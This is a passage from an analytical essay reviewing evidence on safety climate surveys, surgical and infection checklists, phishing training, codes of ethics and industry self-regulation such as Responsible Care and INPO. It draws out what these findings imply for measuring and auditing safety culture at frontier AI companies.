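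The link also varies a lot between workplaces. Beus and colleagues estimated that the true correlation between climate and later injuries could be anywhere from −0.65 to 0.18 depending on the setting, so some workplaces may have no link. Answers about managers' commitment to safety predicted injuries more consistently, with a correlation of −0.30 and a range of −0.41 to −0.18. Workplaces that scored well on safety procedures and safety communication had slightly more injuries afterwards. This result comes from only four small studies and could easily be chance, but it suggests that questions about management are more useful in a short questionnaire than questions about paperwork.

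Scores also seem to predict injuries less well as time passes. The correlation was weaker when researchers counted injuries over a longer period after the survey, and the length of that period explained 39% of the differences between studies. This seems to conflict with the National Academies committee's view that the culture of a large organisation changes too slowly for an annual survey to be worthwhile. Both could be true if surveys measure something that changes faster than culture, such as how staff feel about their current managers.

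### Which causes which

In most of the early studies, researchers surveyed workers and then looked up the injuries of the previous months or years. Clarke treated this as a weaker way to test whether safety climate affects injuries. Beus and colleagues argue that it instead tests whether injuries affect the climate, because the climate measured in a survey can't affect injuries that have already happened. For example, if a colleague loses a finger in a machine, you learn something about how much your employer cares about machine guards, and you answer the next survey accordingly.

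Beus and colleagues found that injuries predicted later scores slightly better than scores predicted later injuries, whereas Clarke had found the opposite. Neither difference is large. Both effects are probably real, and a low score probably reflects past accidents in part. If a frontier developer surveyed its staff a month after a public failure, the result would reflect the failure as well as the culture.

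Dangerous work alone can also produce a correlation between survey scores and injuries. Many surveys ask how risky the job is, and a roofer will truthfully say it is risky even if the employer is careful. Beus and colleagues found such questions in half of the questionnaires that included items irrelevant to safety climate. These questions inflated the apparent link between climate and injuries because people in risky jobs get hurt more often.

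Studies that follow the same workers for years can separate these effects to some extent, but their results are mixed. Morrow and colleagues describe a five-year study in which a good safety climate raised workers' motivation to work safely, motivation improved their behaviour, and better behaviour went with fewer accidents the next year. But the climate score itself did not predict the next year's accidents. Another study, of 13 offshore oil and gas installations, found correlations in the expected direction, but they were too weak to be statistically significant in such a small sample.

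The best evidence would come from changing the culture of some workplaces, chosen at random, and leaving the others alone. Dov Zohar and Tal Polachek came close to this in a field experiment published in 2014. They asked workers what their supervisors had talked about in their latest conversation, and gave half of the supervisors two sessions of individual feedback on how they balanced safety and productivity. Climate scores and the results of independent safety audits improved in the groups whose supervisors got feedback. This is encouraging because it shows that supervisors can shift a climate in a few months by talking differently. But the experiment measured audits rather than serious accidents, and it tested changes in supervisors rather than top managers. A literature review for the NRC by PNNL, a US government laboratory, called for more attention to how organisations create, maintain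 and strengthen their safety cultures, which is roughly what an AI company would need to know.

### The nuclear plant study

Worker injuries are a poor proxy for the accidents people fear from nuclear power or AI. A plant can prevent falls from ladders and still mismanage its reactor. Morrow and colleagues therefore compared survey scores with measures of how safely whole plants were running.

The survey took place in the summer of 2010 and covered 63 sites, or 97% of the operating nuclear plants in the United States. Of the 6,333 people invited, 48% responded, and 2,876 gave usable answers, an average of 46 per site. The researchers began with 110 statements, kept 60, and sorted them into nine topics, such as management commitment, willingness to raise concerns, and questioning attitude. They then compared each plant's average with eleven measures of its performance in the same year and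 the next.

Plants with better scores had fewer unplanned emergency shutdowns, with a correlation of −0.37 in 2010 and −0.27 in 2011. They also had fewer chemical impurities in their systems (−0.27, then −0.45). Of the 22 correlations between the overall score and a performance measure, 13 were statistically significant, all in the expected direction. Chance alone would have produced about one significant correlation, so the survey did measure something about how well people ran the plants.

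The overall score did not correlate significantly with the rate of accidents to workers in either year, although most earlier research had used that rate as its measure. Morrow and colleagues suspect that such accidents are too rare to show a pattern. Reactor disasters are far rarer, and no plant had one during the study, so it provides no direct evidence on whether a good score makes them less likely.

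Another reason for caution is that some of the performance measures came from NRC inspectors, who recorded whether a fault reflected a wider weakness in areas that the NRC links to safety culture. Some of the survey's statements also came from the NRC's inspection programme. To that extent, the study compared two opinions about the same thing. The measures of emergency shutdowns and water chemistry don't have this problem.

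Morrow and colleagues also tried to predict each measure from all nine topics at once. Together, the topics explained 24% of the variation in emergency shutdowns in the same year, but with nine topics and only 63 plants, some of the fit is bound to be due to chance. After the standard correction for this, the figure is 12% for the same year and 6% for the following year. Two of the three researchers worked for the NRC and the third for the industry's own safety institute, which owned the survey data. They called the findings exploratory and said that a single survey could not establish cause.

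Nearly all workers in the survey strongly agreed that raising safety concerns was their own responsibility, with an average of 6.54 out of 7, but their answers had little connection with how the plant performed. Answers about whether *other people* spotted and reported problems had a much stronger connection. An AI company that asked its engineers whether they cared about safety would probably get similarly positive and uninformative answers.

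### Why a low incident count can be a bad sign

All of these studies depend on accurate accident counts, but people often don't report accidents. Beus and colleagues cite a 2009 US government audit suggesting that up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses may go unreported, because workers fear punishment or don't want to lose a bonus for a clean record.

A team with more recorded errors may be reporting more of them rather than making more. The best-known evidence is a study of drug errors that Amy Edmondson published in 1996. She compared eight units in two hospitals and expected the better-run teams to make fewer errors, but the units whose nurses rated their managers and teams more highly had more recorded errors. A second researcher, who knew neither the ratings nor the error counts, then interviewed staff and watched them work. He found that people discussed mistakes openly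 in some units and hid them in others, and that the open units tended to have the high counts. Edmondson concluded that the better teams were probably more willing to report errors, not more likely to make them. She later studied this willingness as "psychological safety". Eight units is a very small sample, but the explanation is plausible, and it applies wherever a count depends on people reporting their own mistakes.

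Suppose two AI labs each have 100 real safety incidents in a year, and staff report 80 at the first lab and 20 at the second. The labs are equally dangerous for now, but the first is in a better position because it can investigate 80 faults instead of 20. Comparing only the reported counts would make the first lab look four times as dangerous.

Changes in the count over time can mislead in the same way. If the second lab halves its real incidents to 50 and persuades staff to report 60% of them, its count rises from 20 to 30. If staff at the first lab become afraid of their managers and report only 40 of its next 100 incidents, its count halves although nothing has improved.

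To tell these cases apart, someone has to look for incidents without relying on the people who might hide them. An auditor could search a random sample of a lab's computer logs for incidents and check how many of them staff had already reported. If staff had reported 20 out of 25, the reporting rate would be about 80%, and 80 reports in total would imply roughly 100 incidents. This is easier at AI companies than in hospitals, because software can record most of what a model does. But the auditor can only count the incidents he recognises, and he may miss a new kind of failure.

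Under-reporting also makes the injury studies harder to interpret. If staff in a good climate report more of their injuries, the true link between climate and injuries is stronger than the published correlations. But if frightened workers hide their injuries and also praise their managers in the survey, the worst workplaces will have good scores and few recorded injuries, and the published correlations will overstate the link. The studies don't show which effect is larger.

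### Outside ratings of AI companies

Outsiders who want to judge a frontier developer's culture have mostly had to rely on documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is one of the more thorough assessments of this kind. The researchers, who work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies, scored twelve developers' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, they published quotations from the framework, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so readers can see how the score was reached.

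Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%. Risk culture is one of six topics under governance, along with decision-making, internal challenge, audit, board oversight, and transparency. Governance scores were also low, with a median of 20%, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit.

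These numbers measure written commitments, not culture. Stelling and colleagues say that such commitments may not match what companies do, that they scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and that scoring takes subjective judgement. A company that scored 18% could have careful engineers and a badly written framework, and it could triple its score just by copying paragraphs from its competitors.

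The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, publishes a broader assessment, the AI Safety Index. Stelling and colleagues describe it as covering 33 indicators in six domains, many of them outside the frameworks. This makes it harder for a company to score well by polishing a single document. But an outside rater can see little of how people in a company treat colleagues who bring bad news.

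*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors check developers' safety and security claims using non-public information, including governance records, the allocation of computing power, and interviews with staff. Auditors would look at the whole company, not only its models. They would review slow-changing things such as governance and safety culture in depth from time to time, carry out extra reviews after a serious incident or a major release, and monitor fast-changing software automatically.

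Auditors with access to a company's staff and internal records could study its culture better than anyone relying on public documents, because they could compare what people say with what they did. If executives say safety research is a priority, auditors can check the records of who got computing power to see how often a product got it instead. If staff say that managers act on their reports, an auditor can pick thirty old reports and find out what happened to each one.

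Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to audit at either of the top two levels. Brundage and colleagues also worry that auditing could become box-ticking. Some of them work for organisations that already assess AI systems and might expect to get the work, so the proposal deserves close scrutiny, though not dismissal on those grounds.

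A staff survey would be cheaper and could start sooner. No frontier developer is widely known to have published a safety survey of its staff, although some may well run them privately. If every developer asked the same questions through a third party that kept the answers anonymous, outsiders could at least compare the results.

They still couldn't use the results to predict accidents, as the nuclear researchers tried to. With 63 plants, a correlation has to be about 0.25 to be statistically significant. With twelve AI companies it would have to be about 0.58, well above any correlation between safety climate and accidents in the meta-analyses. Comparing each company with its own earlier results would make more sense. If the share of engineers who say they would report a colleague's mistake falls from 80% to 55% in the year after a new chief executive arrives, the board has a reason to investigate,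 even if nobody can turn the drop into a probability of disaster.

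## Do checklists and compulsory training change behaviour on their own?

A company can introduce a checklist or a compulsory course within weeks, whatever its staff think about safety. Researchers have tested these measures more thoroughly in medicine than in other fields, because hospitals repeat the same procedures thousands of times and count the deaths. Checklists have changed what hospital staff do, mainly where somebody spent months helping them use the list, but patients did not always benefit. Compulsory courses in computer security, which any AI company could copy, seem to achieve very little.

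### One surgical checklist, three results

In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a checklist for surgery. The surgical team goes through its 19 items aloud, some before the anaesthetic, some before the first cut, and the rest before the patient leaves the room. They check who the patient is, where the surgeon will cut, whether the patient has had antibiotics, and later whether the needle and sponge count is complete. They also introduce themselves by name and role, and the surgeon tells the others what might go wrong.

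Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a surgical checklist in eight hospitals, in cities including Seattle, London, New Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals adopted the checklist and 3,955 afterwards, and deaths fell by almost half. Other hospitals quickly adopted it, and Britain's National Health Service began a national programme within weeks.

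In July 2010, the government of Ontario, Canada, began requiring hospitals to publish how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared deaths and complications in the three months before each hospital adopted its checklist with those in the three months after. Across 101 hospitals and more than 200,000 operations, it found no significant fall in either.

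The Norwegian study, *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015), introduced the checklist to five surgical specialties in two hospitals, one specialty every three to four weeks, in random order. The specialties still waiting served as a comparison, which is called a stepped-wedge design. Complications fell by more than a third.

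| Where | Operations before | Operations after | Complications | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals worldwide | 3,733 | 3,955 | 11.0% → 7.0% | 1.5% → 0.8% |
| Ontario | 109,341 | 106,370 | 3.86% → 3.82% (not significant) | 0.71% → 0.65% (not significant) |
| Norway | 2,212 | 3,083 | 19.9% → 12.4% | 1.6% → 1.0% (not significant) |

The Norwegian complication rate of 12.4% includes operations in which the team skipped some or all of the checklist; the rate was 11.5% when the team completed it. The second Norwegian death rate covers only patients whose team completed the checklist. The three groups of researchers counted complications differently, so the rates can be compared within a row but not between rows.

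### Why the results disagree

Haynes and colleagues had no comparison group, so any other improvement at the eight hospitals during the study would look like an effect of the checklist. Staff may also work more carefully when they know researchers are counting their mistakes. Haynes and colleagues doubted that a general trend could explain so large a change in less than a year, and the improvement remained when they allowed for whether an observer was in the room.

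At one hospital, though, complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0% with almost no change in the six safety steps the researchers tracked, such as giving antibiotics within the hour before the first cut. Staff took all six steps for 94.1% of patients before the checklist and 94.2% afterwards. The team briefings may explain the drop in complications, since the hospital had not held them before, but extra attention or luck could also explain it.

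The Norwegian trial is better protected against such errors, though less than a fully randomised trial would be. Chance decided only the order in which five specialties introduced the checklist, and within each specialty the checklist always came after the comparison period. Haugen and colleagues adjusted for the date and for differences between patients, and the effect remained. The doctors who recorded the complications didn't know what the researchers were measuring.

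In *Causal Analysis of World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation Quality* (2019), Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues studied 3,702 operations at one of the two hospitals to find out how the list had worked. Surgical infections had fallen from 7.4% to 3.6%. Over the same period, the share of patients who got antibiotics before the first cut rose from 54.5% to 63.1%, and the use of warm-air blankets, which also help to prevent infection, rose from 35.3% to 42.4%. The researchers concluded that the checklist had improved care, which had in turn improved results.

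These changes in care are too small to explain the whole fall. Even if every infection had occurred in a patient who didn't get antibiotics in time, and timely antibiotics always prevented infection, the change in antibiotic use would have cut infections by only about a fifth. The same calculation for the blankets gives about a tenth, but infections fell by half. They also seemed to fall in the 256 operations where the team ignored the checklist altogether, although this result was only borderline significant. Better teamwork or something unrelated to the checklist may account for the rest.

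In Ontario, teams may have ticked the boxes without doing the checks. After June 2010, the combined rate of checklist use reported by the province's hospitals never fell below 98% of operations. The patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape doubted such figures in an editorial described in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. There is good reason to agree with him, because teams in the Norwegian trial completed the whole list in only 73.4% of operations, even with people in the operating theatres to help them.

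Urbach and colleagues mention a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed a compulsory checklist in just 39% of operations. Deaths there fell only among patients whose teams had completed it. This could mean that partly completing the checklist does no good, but teams may well abandon the list when a patient is dying, which would produce the same pattern. Urbach and colleagues thought such differences between patients probably explained much of the result.

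The Norwegian hospitals also gave their staff more help. An implementation team gave advice in the operating theatres, met the surgical teams two weeks after the introduction and again after two months, and hung posters outside the theatres showing how often people were using the list. Ontario required no formal team training, but 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals said they had run a special programme or course when they introduced their list, so a course beforehand may do less than advice from a colleague in the operating theatre.

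Ontario's hospitals probably also had less to gain. In the eight-hospital study, deaths fell mostly in the four hospitals in poorer countries, where the rate went from 2.1% to 1.0%. In the four in richer countries it went from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could be chance. The Ontario figures don't rule out a benefit, because they are compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. A 10% reduction would save many lives across a province but could be too small for a study of 200,000 operations to detect.

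Later evidence hasn't settled the matter. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found inconsistent improvements in adverse events after surgery. The Scottish results are more encouraging. According to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, another review, Ramsay and colleagues (2019) associated the checklist with a 36.6% relative reduction in deaths around surgery. The death rate had barely been falling before Scotland introduced the checklist, and patients who did not have surgery saw no similar improvement, so a general improvement in Scottish hospitals is an unlikely explanation. But the checklist was part of a national safety programme, and the rest of the programme may have helped.

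The surgical checklist probably does prevent complications when teams really use it, though fewer than the 2009 study implied. It may not need a change of culture first. Complications fell in the Norwegian operating theatres, even though Haugen and colleagues surveyed staff there and did not find the improvement in safety culture they had expected. This counts against the idea that a checklist can only work by changing people's attitudes, but it doesn't show that one would work in a hospital where nurses are afraid of surgeons.

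### How Michigan reduced infections

Another well-known medical checklist deals with central venous catheters, tubes that run into a large vein and can carry bacteria into the blood. The intensive-care specialist Peter Pronovost and colleagues introduced it across Michigan, and in 2006 they published results from 103 intensive-care units. Its five steps required doctors to wash their hands, clean the patient's skin with a particular disinfectant, use full sterile coverings, avoid the groin where possible, and remove any catheter the patient no longer needed.

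Before the project, the units averaged 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days (a catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day). After 16 to 18 months, they averaged 1.4, according to the results reproduced in The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* The rate fell by more than 80%, but the project had no comparison group.

The sociologist Mary Dixon-Woods and colleagues, in *Explaining Michigan* (2011), gave most of the credit to the programme around the five-line checklist. Units joined partly because others had joined and they didn't want to be left out. Their staff then became part of a network of people doing the same work in other hospitals, whose good opinion they wanted to keep. The organisers persuaded staff, many of whom had thought infections were unavoidable in intensive care, that they could solve the problem. Each unit also collected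 figures on its own infections, which made it hard for staff to believe that all was well when it wasn't.

The organisers also used what Dixon-Woods and colleagues call "hard edges", meaning that they could be tough when persuasion wasn't enough. The clearest example is that staff were to stop a doctor who skipped a step, except in an emergency. If a nurse has this power and knows that the hospital will back her, she can stop a surgeon who ignores the checklist, rather than only record that he did.

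Dixon-Woods and colleagues, including Pronovost, worked out this explanation after the event. People who have run a programme may overrate the parts that took the most effort. Nobody has properly tested the explanation by giving some units only the checklist and others the checklist with the network, the figures and the authority to stop a doctor.

England tried to repeat the project between 2009 and 2011 under the name Matching Michigan, copying the behavioural measures as well as the technical ones. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* reports that infections in adult units fell by 60%, which seems at first to confirm the American result.

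Julian Bion and colleagues, who published the English results in 2013, were more cautious. The infection rate in adult units fell from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter-days, but it was already falling, and it did not fall faster after the units were trained. Infections that patients had picked up before reaching intensive care, which the programme didn't target, declined in parallel. English hospitals had been under pressure for years to reduce infections, so much of the improvement would probably have happened without the programme.

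The units also varied a lot in how they detected, diagnosed and reported infections. A unit that takes fewer blood samples will find fewer infections, even if its patients are no safer.

The English experience also makes the Michigan result less certain. A background trend alone is unlikely to explain a fall of more than 80% in a year and a half, but without a comparison group we can't know how much it contributed.

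### Better practice without fewer deaths

The main doubt so far has been whether staff followed the checklist. In a trial in India, they followed much more of it, but this made no measurable difference to their patients.

In *Outcomes of implementing a coaching-based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist program in India*, Semrau, Hirschhorn and colleagues (2017) matched 120 health facilities in Uttar Pradesh in pairs and randomly chose one from each pair to receive the programme. The checklist covered 28 practices, such as washing hands, measuring the mother's blood pressure, and giving the drug oxytocin soon after the birth to prevent heavy bleeding.

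The programme combined the checklist with coaching. Over eight months, nurses trained as coaches made an average of 42 of the 43 planned day-long visits to each facility, coming twice a week at first and then less often. They encouraged staff to use the list and helped them identify what was stopping them, while more senior coaches worked with the managers. The programme did not provide clinical training, money or medical supplies.

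Independent observers watched births at 15 of the pairs and scored 18 of the practices. After two months, staff at the coached facilities performed 73% of them, compared with 42% at the others. After twelve months, four months after the coaching ended, the figures were 62% and 44%. Use of the checklist fell from 57% of admissions to 17%.

Semrau and colleagues then compared outcomes for mothers and babies within a week of birth, across about 157,000 births. At the coached facilities, 15.1% of births ended in a stillbirth, the death of the mother or baby, or a serious complication for the mother, compared with 15.3% at the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, and deaths alone did not differ significantly either.

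Semrau and colleagues maintain that the practices are worth following because separate evidence supports each one. They suspect that care didn't improve enough, or didn't improve in the ways that mattered most. Staff at the coached facilities still washed their hands properly in only 35% of births. They measured blood pressure more often, which can reveal a dangerous condition, but didn't give more of the drug that treats it. They may also have lacked the skill to deal with complications, or a good hospital to send the worst cases to.

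*Does adherence to evidence-based practices during childbirth prevent perinatal mortality?* analysed 3,274 births from the trial. Each extra practice that staff performed was associated with 18% lower odds that the baby would be stillborn or die in its first week. This link can't be purely cause and effect. At two months, staff at the coached facilities were performing between five and six more of the 18 practices than staff elsewhere. If each had reduced the odds of death by 18%, together they would have reduced them by about two-thirds, and a trial of this size would almost certainly have detected that. The link is probably partly due to staff skipping steps when a birth is already going badly, and to facilities that follow more of the practices being better in other ways too.

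An AI company could have the same problem. Its engineers might run every safety test on their list, honestly and on time, and still release a dangerous model because the tests can't detect what is wrong with it. An auditor who checked only whether staff had followed the list would find no fault.

### Compulsory security training

Phishing emails trick people into giving away a password or opening a harmful link. At an AI company, a single stolen password could help a thief reach an unreleased model. Many employers respond to phishing with a compulsory annual course and simulated phishing emails. Anyone who falls for one of these simulated emails immediately sees a page of advice, a method known as embedded training.

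Grant Ho and colleagues tested phishing training at UC San Diego Health, an American hospital system, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025). They sent ten simulated phishing emails over eight months to about 19,500 employees, whom they randomly assigned to different kinds of embedded training or to none. On average, the trained groups' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained group's. Having recently taken the compulsory annual course made no significant difference.

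An earlier field experiment had an even worse result. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), researchers gave the advice page to half of the participants at a large company. In that half, 801 people clicked on two or more of the simulated emails, compared with 647 in the other half. The result was surprising because a specialised company had designed the page according to the usual guidelines. The researchers warned that this kind of training might make people more susceptible to phishing.

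Lain and Jost (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, found that embedded training can help by periodically reminding people that phishing exists. People rarely read the advice itself, because they are short of time and don't expect it to be useful. This is compatible with the 2021 result. Both halves of that company received the simulated emails, so the experiment could only measure what the advice page added.

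Lain and Jost conclude that phishing is a problem of attention rather than knowledge, even for the people who fall for it most often, and that mandatory training therefore doesn't help them. Most employees could pass a test on suspicious links, but they still click on one when they are busy trying to finish something else.

A surgical checklist prevents forgotten steps better than a course does, because the team uses it at the moment when someone might forget one. Similarly, an AI company that wants engineers to read the raw output of a safety test before a launch would probably do better to build that step into its release software than to teach it once a year. The software would block the launch until a named person had recorded what they found in the output.

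### Checklists for AI teams

In 2020 Michael Madaio, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft Research, designed a checklist to help developers build fairer AI systems. They had noticed that companies were publishing AI ethics principles too abstract for engineers to apply, according to the summary of their paper in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*.

Madaio and colleagues asked 48 people who built AI systems how they dealt with fairness at the time, what they would want from a checklist, what worried them about one, and how their organisations might use it. They repeatedly revised their draft checklist in response.

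Work on fairness was largely improvised and often depended on individuals who pushed for it. Madaio and colleagues thought a checklist could make it a regular process and give these people more support. An engineer's request for another week to test a system on different groups of users is easier to dismiss if it looks like her personal project. If the company's checklist requires the test, her manager has to explain why the team should skip it. Her position then resembles that of the nurse in Michigan, except that a checklist alone doesn't let her stop a launch.

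Madaio and colleagues also warned that people may misuse a checklist if it doesn't fit their needs, and that its effect will depend on the organisation. A procedure can't settle a disagreement about values either, since two engineers can both tick a box to confirm that a system is fair and mean different things by "fair".

Their study found out what practitioners wanted from a checklist, but did not measure whether teams that used one behaved differently or built fairer systems. It is therefore weaker evidence than even the early surgical studies, which counted complications before and after the checklist was introduced. It also provides no evidence against Manheim's objection that most AI risks don't suit routines.

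A frontier developer could test a checklist on its own staff fairly easily. If it had ten teams preparing models for release, it could introduce the list to one team at a time in random order, as the Norwegian hospitals did. A small group could plant harmless faults in the testing software, so the developer wouldn't have to wait for an accident to see whether the list worked. The developer could then compare how many planted faults each team found before and after getting the list. If teams ticked "checked the logs" before every release and still missed most of the faults, the developer would know not to rely on the ticks.

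## Do codes of ethics and published commitments change what companies do?

Research in other fields suggests that codes of ethics and published commitments do little unless somebody enforces them, and so far hardly anyone has had the power to enforce the safety commitments that AI companies have published since 2023. A surgical team reads its checklist at a set moment, just before the first cut, but people have to notice for themselves when a code of ethics applies, often when they would rather not. The same is true of most of the AI companies' commitments.

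### Does a code change individual decisions?

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, adopted a code of ethics in 1972 and intends it as a basis for decisions at work. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether it works that way by giving 11 short dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. They adapted most of the dilemmas from questions programmers had asked on an online forum, on topics such as collecting users' data or being honest with a customer.

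Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them that the company's culture was built on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it was built on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text.

The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among either students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars run more cleanly whenever it detected an inspection. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code were willing to write software that would evade a test, as were 21 of the 56 who hadn't seen it.

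The experiment could have missed a modest effect. On a dilemma that split people evenly, the two groups of professionals would have had to differ by about 19 percentage points to produce a statistically significant result. The comparison group had also just been told that their employer cared about ethics, so the experiment tested only what the text of the code adds to a general reminder. McNamara and colleagues cite studies from other fields, including six in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code and two that found no effect.

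Knowing about a real case seemed to matter more. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story would write the software, while 12 of the other 44 would. The students were not randomly assigned to know the story, and those who follow the news may differ in other ways. Still, this gives some support to Suleyman's proposal that companies publicise their failures, because an engineer may remember what happened to Volkswagen more easily than a principle about avoiding harm.

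*Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010) pooled more than thirty years of studies of unethical decisions at work. Merely having a code had no detectable effect, but people behaved better where they thought their employer enforced one. Several of the influences examined were better predictors of what people did than of what they said they would do, so an experiment on stated intentions, like the one on the ACM code, may understate effects on behaviour.

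The finding about enforcement depends on a limited number of studies, according to *Good apples in good barrels*, a later study of the same question. The finding may also partly reflect whom companies hire and promote, since those that enforce their codes probably differ from others in this too. The later study also reports that conscientious people respond more to enforcement, though they presumably need it least.

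### How a policy and the work come apart

Sociologists call it decoupling when an organisation adopts a policy on paper but keeps working as before. The idea goes back to a 1977 article by John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who argued that organisations often adopt formal structures to look legitimate. Suppose an AI company's safety framework gives the head of safety the right to delay a launch, but the product team sets launch dates in a meeting she isn't invited to. She could object afterwards, when the advertising is booked and customers are waiting, but she never does, so the framework has no effect on launches even though everything in it is true.

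*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) notes that companies may adopt a standard symbolically through either deception or naivety. An outsider sees the same result in both cases. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the nuclear industry. It cites research on Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that critical safety problems persisted despite formal compliance because people had learned to overlook uncomfortable knowledge.

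A shared standard can make matters worse. Without one, each company would respond to public pressure in its own way, and outsiders could learn something from the differences. Once all of them have signed the same document, a careless company looks much like a careful one, and after an accident it can use its membership to argue that it followed accepted practice. King and Lenox call this a smoke screen, which works only as long as outsiders can't measure what each company does.

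### The chemical industry's promise

Researchers could test the American chemical industry's main attempt to police itself by looking at how much pollution companies reported.

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the reputation of the whole chemical industry suffered. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. It consisted of ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them.

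The codes required companies to take certain actions but set no targets for the results. For instance, a company had to keep reducing its waste but chose by how much, so it could have met the requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so by the time of King and Lenox's study.

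King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a government register in which factories report their emissions. Their data covered 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business.

The companies that joined Responsible Care were dirtier, on this measure, than those that stayed out, and as members they reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The difference in pace was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between companies. But this stricter method can estimate the effect only from companies that joined or left during the period, and most did neither. The study is therefore better evidence that Responsible Care failed to speed up progress than that it slowed it.

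Members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme improved no faster after it began than before, while non-members sped up, possibly because campaigners and regulators turned their attention to companies that hadn't signed. Without non-members for comparison, the programme would have looked like a success. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so any member could truthfully have reported steady improvement.

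King and Lenox acknowledge weaknesses in their study. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies and so looked dirtier than they were, and emissions are only one of the things the codes covered. But a later study that corrected for companies' choice to join also found unfavourable results for the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that members' plants polluted more than comparable plants outside the programme.

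But the same two economists found in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) that membership in Responsible Care reduced accidents. To separate the programme's effect from differences between companies that join and those that don't, they used the pressure that regulators put on companies over pollution. This pressure made companies more likely to join, and the economists assumed that it didn't affect accidents in any other way. If it also made managers more careful in general, the study's estimate of the programme's effect is too high.

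If both results are right, companies kept the part of the promise that served their own interests. An explosion destroys the company's plant and may kill its workers, whereas most of the harm from steady emissions falls on the neighbours. The same may happen with AI companies' commitments. A company has its own reasons to prevent the theft of a model it spent billions on, but would suffer only a small part of the harm if somebody used the model to make a pathogen.

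Responsible Care may also have protected the chemical industry's shared reputation, which was what the industry most wanted. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that the harm one chemical company's accident did to the others grew after a major crisis in the industry and shrank once the industry had formed its self-regulatory body. A trade association can protect its members' reputation in this way even if they pollute as much as before.

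In 2005 the association began requiring members to get certification from a third party. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared members with non-members before and after the change, using data on 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010. Certification had no statistically significant effect on accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so a small benefit would be hard to detect, but the result is a reason not to assume that outside audits make voluntary commitments effective.

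### The nuclear industry's promise

American nuclear companies also acted after a disaster. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and later that year the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The teams include experienced staff from other companies' plants, who watch the work, interview people and know from their own jobs what a badly run control room looks like. INPO then rates the plant. It keeps the ratings from the public but presents them to the chief executives of all the companies together, so a chief executive whose plant is badly run has to face peers who know about it. The industry's mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

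The NRC, the government regulator, can shut a plant down. By the time of King and Lenox's study, INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC inspected the plant itself and then ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who concluded in his 1994 book on INPO that it was highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents, called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO rarely had to turn to the NRC, but every chief executive knew that it could.

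King and Lenox suggest from this contrast that self-regulation may need explicit penalties administered by informed outsiders. King's Tuck School of Business essay, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, similarly lists impartial checks and a threat from campaigners or the government among the features of programmes that work.

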